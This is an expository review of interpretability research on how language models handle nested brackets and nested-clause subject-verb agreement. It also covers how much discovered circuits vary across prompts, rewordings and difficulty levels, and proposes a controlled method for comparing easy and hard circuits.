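The stack takes up a small, 24-dimensional part of the residual stream. It has room for six open brackets, each with one dimension for whether that place in the stack is occupied and three for the kind of bracket. When Ji and colleagues removed this part from the output of the components that update the stack, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Like the noisy components in the parenthesis task, the last three MLPs are active during the task but work against the correct answer on average. Removing any one MLP's contribution to the closing-bracket scores raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

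Some of the results bear on depth. In a separate test on fully nested strings with 1 to 15 open brackets, Ji and colleagues fitted the part of the residual stream that depends on the stack as a sum:

stack signal = b + Σ (oᵢ + eᵢ), for i = 1 to d.

Here *d* is the depth, *b* is a constant vector, oᵢ indicates that place *i* is occupied, and eᵢ indicates which kind of bracket is there. In this description, each further level adds a term to the same signal. The four possible values of eᵢ form nearly the same geometric shape at every place, but the shape is 6.15 times as large at place 15 as at place 1. Later brackets therefore leave a stronger trace, which could help the model pick out the innermost one, which it has to close next. However, the fitted sum accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variation in the residual stream at the three reported layers.

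A linear probe on layer 5 also identified deeper brackets less accurately. It was right 79% of the time for the outermost bracket, 61% for the second, 57% for the third and 50% for the fourth, where guessing would give about 25%. This could mean that the stored stack becomes less accurate with depth, but deep brackets are also rarer in the strings. The test data had 7,605 positions with at least one open bracket and only 1,690 with at least four, so the probe probably had fewer deep examples to learn from.

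Ji and colleagues found their 26 components using strings that mix shallow and deep positions, so the circuit describes an average over depths. They could have missed a component that matters only at levels deeper than the tenth, because its average effect could be too small. The fitted sum suggests that the model stores deeper brackets in a similar form, but it doesn't show whether the same heads and MLPs write and read all of them. One could test this by ablating each component separately at shallow and deep positions, using only positions where the model ranks the correct closing bracket first.

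## Subject-verb agreement in nested clauses

Clauses nest much as brackets do, so the clause that opens last has to close first. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the inner verb "watches" has to agree with "father", and the outer verb "know" with "boys". After "tree", a language model has to choose between "watches" and "watch", and only one of the three nouns so far, "father", determines the correct form.

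A noun between a subject and its verb, called a *distractor*, can cause agreement errors even without nesting. People sometimes produce "The keys to the cabinet is" because the singular "cabinet" comes just before the verb. Distractors and nested clauses make agreement harder, but they don't change the rule that a verb matches its own subject in number (singular or plural).

The fullest account of what happens as agreement gets harder comes from research on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a standard kind of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and can't look back at earlier ones, so it has to store anything it will need later in a fixed set of units, each of which carries a single value from one word to the next.

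### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined an English LSTM with 1,300 units, trained on Wikipedia. They switched off one unit at a time and checked how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. Only two units consistently mattered when the distractor and the subject differed in number. One mattered only for plural subjects, and switching it off reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92% to 48%. The other mattered only for singular subjects, and switching it off reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87% to 54%.

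At each word, a unit updates its value as follows:

new value = f · old value + i · candidate.

The candidate is what the network would store at the current word, and *f* and *i* are gates that range from 0 to 1. At the subject, *i* is high and *f* is low, so the unit stores the subject's number. Soon after, *i* drops to about 0 and *f* rises to about 1, so the unit keeps the plural until the verb and "car" does not change it. A third unit seems to control these gates. It stays active from the subject to its verb, even when a whole clause separates them, and its connections keep *f* high and *i* low in both number units.

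Many other units also encode number, but each new noun overwrites the number they store. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these *short-range* units. After "The boys near the car", they encode singular, the number of "car", so they don't help with distractors. Switching them off hurt performance on easy sentences, such as "The boy greets the guy", more than switching off ten random units did, whereas switching off either long-range unit made little difference.

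All these units run on every sentence, so a distractor shifts influence from one group to the other without involving new units. Distance has some effect by itself. With "openly and deliberately" between subject and verb, removing a long-range unit lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 80%. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always encoded the correct grammatical number. The short-range units may have caused these errors by favoring the wrong verb form. GPT-2 XL's failure to close parentheses was similar, because its reliable components contributed too little.

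### Predicting a failure

If so few units carry grammatical number over a distance, they may be able to track only one subject at a time. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, worked out what this limit would mean for nested clauses. The table works through an example.

| Text so far | Long-range units hold | Short-range units hold |
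|---|---|---|
| The boys | plural | plural |
| The boys that the father | plural | singular |
| The boys that the father near the trees | plural | plural |

The next word should be "watches", but neither group still holds the number of "father". The gates that protect "boys" from distractors have also kept "father" out. The outer verb should cause less trouble, because the long-range units still hold the plural when the network reaches it. The network should therefore fail on the shorter subject-verb dependency and succeed on the longer one, whereas an explanation based on distance alone would predict the opposite.

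The failure should occur only if both dependencies are open at the same time and both are long. To test this, the researchers compared four types of sentence, with 4,096 examples of each. They used Italian, partly because the available Italian LSTM handled nesting better than the English one. The table gives translations, with the results for sentences whose two subjects differ in number. The researchers expected the first verb in the successive sentences to be easy and did not test it.

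| Type | Example | Outer or first verb | Inner or second verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves | Not tested | Almost no errors |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Not tested | Almost no errors |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | Better than chance | Many errors, but under 50% |
| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Better than chance | Over 50% errors |

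In the short nested sentences, no distractor follows the inner subject, so the short-range units still hold its number and can partly make up for the occupied long-range ones.

The units behaved as expected too. In successive sentences, the most important long-range unit reset after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it held the outer subject's number until the outer verb. The second most important unit did the same less reliably, and the third didn't carry number over long distances, so there was no obvious spare unit for the inner subject. Few units carried number over long distances in any of the 20 Italian networks that the researchers examined. Switching off just two was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance for plural subjects with a singular distractor.

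### Why accuracy below chance matters

A network that had simply lost the inner subject's number would have to guess between two verb forms, so its accuracy should be about 50%, averaged over singular and plural subjects. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes such a loss in small transformers trained on agreement across distractors. Blocking one attention link from the verb's position to the subject lowered accuracy to about 50% in three of them, while a fourth also used another route.

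To score well below 50%, a network needs a signal that regularly points to the wrong answer. Lakretz and colleagues found that in the long nested sentences, the Italian LSTM usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject, which means it had not lost track of number.

This makes the LSTM a clear example of a model switching from a precise mechanism to a heuristic. The long-range units keep the subject's number across one long dependency, whatever the distractor's number is. When there are two, the network uses a number it still holds, which may come from the outer subject or the latest noun and can be right by luck. In the sentence about the father under the tree, for example, "tree" is singular, so the short-range units would favour the correct "watches". A test that mixed matching and mismatching nouns could therefore show fairly high average accuracy and hide the switch.

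The researchers inferred the cause of the inner-verb errors from the units' activity and the pattern of mistakes. A direct test would be to reverse the stored grammatical number halfway through a nested sentence and check whether the inner verb changes with it. The rarity of nested sentences in training data probably doesn't fully explain the errors, since in related work, LSTMs trained on an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting still failed at greater depths.

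### The same sentences read by people

Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported violations. Some sentences had a verb of the wrong number, and failing to report it counted as an error. Like the network, the students made few errors on successive sentences. On nested ones, a mismatch in number between the two subjects caused more errors at the inner verb than at the outer one, although the outer verb was further from its subject.

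The students and the network differed most on the long nested sentences, where the students stayed above chance at the inner verb, though only narrowly (p = 0.028), and the network did not. The added distractor increased the effect of mismatched subjects in the network, but did not significantly increase it in people. The researchers suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with people able to track two long dependencies at once but not three.

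The tests differed slightly in that the network chose between two verb forms before seeing either, while the students judged a verb they had just read. A student who answered "correct" whenever in doubt would miss most violations, so 50% is a less natural baseline for people. The students also had 40 practice sentences in each session and were told after every answer whether it was right. The network had no practice or feedback, and this difference became important once researchers tested transformers.

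### GPT-2 and three extra words

A transformer can look back at every earlier word, so it has no obvious need for a few units with limited capacity. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) repeated the nested tests in English on four sizes of GPT-2. When the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The keys that the man holds are red", all four models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds") and had an error rate of at most about 20% on the outer verb ("are"). The largest model was close to perfect on both.

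The researchers then added three words, such as "near the cabinet", after the inner subject. All four models now did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. For example, "The keys that the man near the cabinets" should continue with "holds". The models stayed above chance on the outer verb.

The models had a general bias towards plural verbs, but accuracy fell below chance only when there were also two misleading nouns. The bias alone was not enough, since it also applies when only one of the other nouns is plural, and accuracy did not fall below chance there. In the reverse condition, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns, the bias favoured the right answer, and the GPT-2 models stayed above chance while an English LSTM did not.

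This failure resembles the LSTM's, but the experiment measured only which verbs the models chose. Lakretz and colleagues noted that the mechanisms transformers use to process syntax were still poorly understood.

### Examples in the prompt

According to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), Lampinen challenged the comparison between models and people in 2024 because the human participants had received instructions, while the models had to complete bare sentences. Lampinen tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the language model Chinchilla with either two or eight example sentences in the prompt.

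With only two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on more complex nested sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen noted that two examples give a model less information than the instructions gave the human participants.

Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so size may explain part of the difference between the two studies. But the same models improved when given eight examples instead of two, so the prompt also mattered. Failure on sentences without examples is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. It is better evidence of what the model does by default, which still matters because most text does not come with such examples.

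If the examples in a prompt share a layout with the test sentences, a model could pass by learning to match the first verb to the second noun. This would be another heuristic, though it gives the right answer for that layout. Examples in a prompt change the activity of a model's existing components but not its weights. A circuit extracted from sentences without examples could therefore differ from one extracted after two examples, even though the grammar is equally hard in both cases.

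### Structure or plausibility

Another heuristic a model can use to answer questions about a nested sentence is to choose the answer that makes sense. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this, called CenterBench. It has 9,720 questions about 360 *centre-embedded* sentences, in which each clause sits in the middle of another. The sentences have one to six levels of embedding.

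Half the sentences are plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The others have the same structure but pair nouns with implausible verbs, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". If asked what pedaled, a model that relies on structure should answer the train, whereas one that relies on plausibility would answer the bicycle.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a reasoning version of each. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at one level of nesting to between 24% and 52% at six. Whether a sentence was plausible made little difference at one or two levels, but from three levels on, the models did better on plausible sentences. The table shows Claude's accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask what someone did or who did something to them.

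| Levels | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 100% | 93% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% | 100% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

Claude seems to handle deep nesting well in plausible sentences, but its results on implausible ones suggest that much of this success comes from knowing which things usually do which actions. Those results may overstate its reliance on this knowledge, because the verbs in the implausible sentences point to a wrong answer instead of merely giving no help. The two sets of sentences also use different nouns and verbs, so vocabulary could explain some of the gap.

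Madhusudan and colleagues report median gaps between plausible and implausible sentences of 14.6 percentage points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude, across all depths and question types. Yet the average gap for the three models was only a little over 9 points even at six levels. The medians probably ignore the direction of each gap. Plausibility barely affected questions such as "What did the entity that was startled do?", and it lowered accuracy on questions about the consequences of an action from 20.4% to 14.8%. The growing reliance on plausibility is therefore clearest in simple questions about who did what.

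Claude's gap on those questions mostly disappeared when it wrote out its reasoning, but the heuristic can also appear in the written steps. In one case, Gemini matched "cycled around" to a bicycle because that made sense, although the structure required "orbited". These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

A small pilot with 24 people showed no consistent effect of plausibility. Accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% with one, two, three and four levels of nesting. Each figure comes from three people each answering six questions about one sentence, which is too little data to establish a pattern.

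### What researchers have found inside transformers

Some components seem to be involved in agreement generally. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1% of units in seven open models that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Different tests of subject-verb agreement, including some with distractors, shared about 40% of these units on average, compared with 1% expected by chance. The study did not vary the depth of nesting.

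In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of nesting from one to three embedded clauses. They trained linear probes to identify grammatical links between words from the vectors of models including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The probes identified the link between the innermost subject and verb less accurately as nesting deepened, even though the two words were always adjacent. Within a sentence, however, they identified inner links better than outer ones, the reverse of the pattern in LSTMs and people. When a single prepositional phrase separated a subject from its verb, the probes also often linked the verb to the noun in that phrase instead. The probes had learned mostly from adjacent words, so some of these errors probably come from the probes rather than the models.

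Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia 1B carry most of the agreement signal in sentences like "The key to the cabinet is". Ten neurons at the subject process its grammatical number, the head copies this information to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there adjust the scores of the two verb forms, though some of the eight favor the incorrect form.

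The model's preference for the correct verb was measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. Ablating the circuit cut this preference by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. The same circuit also worked across an object relative clause, as in "The keys that the man holds are red", where ablation cut the preference by 76%. In sentences with nothing between subject and verb, ablation cut it by 67%.

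Unlike the LSTM, Pythia therefore seems to use much the same components for near and distant subjects. But losing them would do more harm in harder sentences. In simple ones, the preference for the correct verb starts at 6.49, so a 67% drop still leaves about 2.1. A test that counted only right and wrong answers could make the circuit look unnecessary for simple sentences, and the same may be true of the LSTM's long-range units.

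If GPT-2 uses a similar head, its errors may have a different explanation. An attention head runs again at every position, so it could read "man" before the inner verb and "keys" before the outer one without storing both. Errors would then come from reading the wrong noun rather than from running out of memory. Yao and colleagues tested agreement across clauses, but not two long dependencies at once, and no one appears to have traced a circuit for an inner verb that has its own distractor. For transformers, the evidence that nesting makes a model switch from using structure to using a heuristic is still behavioural.

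## How much circuits differ when difficulty stays the same

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing a circuit found on easy prompts with one found on harder prompts. But circuits found on equally hard prompts also differ, so these comparisons need that difference as a baseline. The addition families, for example, lack one. Several recent studies have found that circuits vary widely within a single task.

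### The same task with new prompts

A connection's score is an average over prompts. For a single prompt, it is

S = Y(patched) − Y(normal),

where *Y* measures the model's answer, for instance as a difference between two logits. If *S* varies between prompts with standard deviation *s*, its average over *n* prompts has a standard error of s/√n. Suppose a connection's true average effect is 0.010, *s* is 0.10, and the circuit includes every connection that scores above 0.008. With 100 prompts, the search will wrongly leave this connection out about 42% of the time. With 600 prompts, it will still do so about 31% of the time. If many connections lie near the cutoff, two searches can return quite different circuits for the same model and task.

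Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured *S* exactly, rather than estimating it from gradients, for every connection in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. A connection's effect varied widely between prompts of the same kind, and the gradient estimate added more noise. They then made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with repeats, from the original one, and reran the whole search on each. They did this for three tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts and changing the search settings. The circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change they tested.

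*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 between circuits found on two halves of the prompts for one version of a task. The circuits were the same size, so each contained about 73% of the other's connections. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 0.026. An overlap of 0.55 between circuits for easy and hard instances would therefore be unremarkable, although it sounds low. The 0.58 baseline is only approximate, because it is a single figure for several tasks and models, and circuits found on half the prompts are probably noisier than circuits found on all of them.

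### Harder versions and reworded versions

The same study created 32 versions of four tasks. Some make the task harder, while others mainly change the wording or the item asked about.

| Task | Harder versions | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | A third person, or an extra sentence | Different name order, passive voice, "Person X" instead of a name |
| Boxes and their contents | Three to eight boxes instead of two | A question about a different box, full stops instead of commas, colours instead of letters |
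| Addition | Three numbers instead of two | The sum in words |
| Continuing a repeated list | A longer pattern to match | None |

The researchers used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and for each model left out the tasks it did poorly. For each version of a task, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on 200 other prompts. They then ran each circuit on other versions of the same task. A circuit failed on another version if it was less faithful than that version's own circuit by more than an allowance for noise. They set the allowance by resampling the test prompts, and its median was 5.6 percentage points.

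| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated list | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In more than two thirds of the pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other version. Both circuits failed in six of the 75 pairs that did not vary the task's complexity and in only one of the 61 that did, so added difficulty was not the main cause of these two-way failures. Three of the six pairs replaced names with letters, and the other three changed only which of eight boxes the question asked about. The one failing pair that varied complexity compared two harder versions of the "John and Mary" task, one with a third person and the other with an extra sentence.

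The box questions are a useful control because the number of boxes and the form of the prompt stay the same. Qwen2.5 7B answered 96% to 99% correctly at the three positions for which the study gives accuracies. But the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.41, close to the 0.42 for the least similar circuits for lists of different lengths. Asking about a different box can therefore change the circuit as much as adding boxes.

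One-way transfer, where one circuit works well on another's prompts but not the reverse, doesn't show that a model needs extra components because a prompt is harder. In Llama, the three-person circuit had a faithfulness of 0.98 on two-person prompts, compared with 0.90 for the two-person circuit. The two-person circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.57 on three-person prompts. This could mean that the harder version uses the easier version's circuit and adds to it, but Qwen's circuits for the first and last box show the same asymmetry. The last-box circuit had a faithfulness of 1.22 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit.

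Some of the failures may also come from the search, which does not always find the best circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found for prompts with the subject's name first had a faithfulness of 0.89 on prompts with an extra sentence, while the circuit found for those prompts had only 0.56. The noise allowance accounts for variation from using new test prompts but not from running the search again. For addition, the allowance was so small that a loss of about 3 points could count as a failure.

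Two circuits can also work on each other's problems while sharing few connections. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, but each was as faithful on the other's sums as the circuit found for those sums. This fits the earlier evidence that a third number doesn't require a new mechanism, although the sums were easy, such as 10 + 30 + 20.

### Grouping prompts before the search

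Averaging over prompts can hide real differences as well as create false ones. When the researchers mixed addition problems and box questions in equal numbers, a single search on Llama found a circuit with faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuits found for each task separately were nearly useless on the other task, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. A faithful circuit for a mix of easy and hard prompts could likewise combine two mechanisms.

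Their remedy is to group the prompts first, then find a circuit for each group. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each set into 20 numbers and group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering method.
4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

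The method groups prompts without using task or version labels. On mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also mostly separated the two versions in the seven pairs where each version's circuit failed on the other. But for the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because their automatic rule typically chose ten when there were only two or three versions.

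Among box questions, the method isolated those about the first and last boxes and scattered those about the middle ones. This matches Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that position is precise at the ends of a list and vague in the middle. But separate groups don't always mean separate mechanisms. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, even though the circuit for each transferred to the other. The groups are best treated, as the researchers also describe them, as hypotheses to test by running the circuits.

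### A circuit for each prompt

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how much circuits vary from one prompt to the next, using six tasks and five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, which were attention heads and whole MLP layers. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then repeated this with individual MLP neurons as the components.

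| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Most prompts for a task use much the same heads and MLP layers, and prompts for other tasks use much the same ones too. Neurons are more specific to a task, but few recur from prompt to prompt. Comparing one easy prompt with one hard prompt would therefore probably show similar heads and MLP layers but different neurons, even if difficulty had no effect. The average share also depends on the cutoff, and it fell to 38.5% when the researchers required a head or MLP layer to appear for every prompt.

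Only addition had attention heads and MLP layers that mattered much more to it than to the other tasks. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on two-digit sums, but only 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. The study did not vary the number of digits. Ablating the same components on longer sums would test whether the models still depend on them.

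The study directly compares easy and hard questions in one case, ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an Easy half and a Challenge half. The models scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower on the Challenge questions. The circuits for the two halves overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96 for heads and MLP layers and by 0.35 to 0.56 for neurons. For every other pair of tasks, the neuron overlap was at most 0.19. Harder science questions therefore seem to use many of the same parts of the model as easier ones.

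It is still unclear how much difficulty changes the circuit, because the study does not report the overlap between two samples of Easy questions. The contrasting prompts contain the same question with the answer options in a different order, so the scores favour components that pick the letter of the right option. Components that work out the science may score low, because the same option is right in both prompts. Under a second scoring method, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, which requires no science, also had a high overlap with ARC (0.46 to 0.86 for heads and MLP layers).

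That second method, relevance patching, changes how the gradients are calculated and often selected different components from the usual method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 for heads and MLP layers, whereas the usual method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A circuit for easy instances from one study is therefore comparable to a circuit for hard instances from another only if both studies scored components in the same way.

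### Ties and extra components

Even with the circuits fixed, the comparison can depend on small details, such as how ties between attention heads are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which three quarters of the weights were zero, taking the ten attention heads with the most connections from each model's circuits. The two sets had an average overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equally many connections, and the program picked among them in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu picked among tied heads at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

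A high overlap can also arise by chance. Across repeated searches on the same model, the most important groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap should therefore be compared with both the value for repeated searches and the value for random selections.

The proofs also vary in difficulty. An easy proof uses one rule, for example to derive "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*. A harder proof then uses a second rule, for example to derive "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". In models trained first on easy proofs and then on a mixture, an average of 34% or 16% of the components in the circuits for harder proofs, depending on the training data, were missing from the circuits for the single rules. With other training schedules, the figure was at most about 5%.

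Sheng and Fu ablated all these extra components in one sparse model. Accuracy on the five kinds of harder proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the corresponding easy proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. This is better evidence of recruitment than a difference in size or overlap, because it shows that the harder proofs depend on components that the easier ones barely need. However, the experiment used a single training run, and when Sheng and Fu removed equal numbers of extra and shared components, the extra ones were not consistently more specific to harder proofs.

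### What else changes when prompts get harder

The harder proofs also have longer answers, so some of the extra components may only help to write the additional tokens. Longer prompts can also make a circuit look larger, as may have happened with nested parentheses. Padding the shorter prompts can separate length from difficulty, as it did for entity lists.

Accuracy usually changes too. In the study of task versions, GPT-2 small was right on about 99% of the basic "John and Mary" prompts but only 61% of those with a third person. When accuracy drops, the circuit for the harder version may include components that cause mistakes, as with long sums, and its faithfulness is less reliable. Versions that researchers expect to be harder are not always harder for the model. Qwen was right on 68% of lists of two boxes but 98% of lists of five. GPT-2's accuracy on repeated lists fell from 100% to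 65% as the pattern grew longer, but all the circuits transferred.

Tokenisation can unintentionally change the task. In Llama 3, 998 is one token but 1002 is two, so a slightly larger sum can require a second forward pass. A circuit measured at the first answer token will then describe only part of the calculation. The study of task versions avoided this by using only numbers and answers that fit in one token, which limited its addition tests to Llama.

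Backup components, which have little effect until another component fails or is removed, are harder to control for. Ablating a head may do no harm on an easy prompt because a backup takes over, but on a hard prompt the backup may be too weak to compensate, or the model may already rely on both. The head would then cross the threshold only on hard prompts and seem newly recruited, although it did the same job on both. Ablating groups of components together can reveal this redundancy, which ablating them one at a time can miss.

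### A test that controls for these differences

A controlled test would begin with easy and hard prompts matched for the token length of both the prompt and the answer. The model should be about equally accurate on both sets, and preferably have a similar margin between the right answer and the main alternative. A third set should reword the easy prompts without making them harder.

Researchers would then draw, say, ten separate samples from each set and find a circuit for each sample, with the same scoring method, several size limits and random choices between ties. Ten easy and ten hard circuits give 45 pairs within each level and 100 pairs across levels. The effect of difficulty on overlap is

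D = (W_easy + W_hard)/2 − B,

where each *W* is the average overlap within a level and *B* is the average across levels. If the overlaps within levels were 0.60 and 0.56 and the overlap across levels were 0.45, *D* would be 0.13. To see whether chance could explain this, one can shuffle the "easy" and "hard" labels. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty circuits into two labelled groups of ten, and a real effect should give a larger *D* than nearly all of them. It should also exceed the *D* for easy and reworded prompts. If rewording also gave 0.13, there would be no reason to credit the change to difficulty.

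Next, each circuit should run on new prompts from both levels. The right comparison for an easy circuit on hard prompts is a hard circuit from a different sample:

loss = F(other hard circuit, hard prompts) − F(easy circuit, hard prompts).

The same calculation in reverse gives the loss for hard circuits on easy prompts. If both losses are near zero, the circuits are probably interchangeable even if they share few connections. If only the easy circuits lose faithfulness, the hard prompts may need additional components. If both lose faithfulness, the model may use different pathways for easy and hard prompts. Ablating the components found only in the hard circuits, individually and in groups, would show whether hard prompts depend on them more than easy ones do.

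Researchers who match accuracy by keeping only the hard prompts that a model answers correctly may be left with the easiest of them. It is better to start with tasks that a model does well at both levels of difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 96% of lists of two boxes and 95% of lists of five, and on 97% of sums with either two or three numbers. For these tasks, researchers would mainly need to equalise the prompt lengths and repeat the search on new samples.
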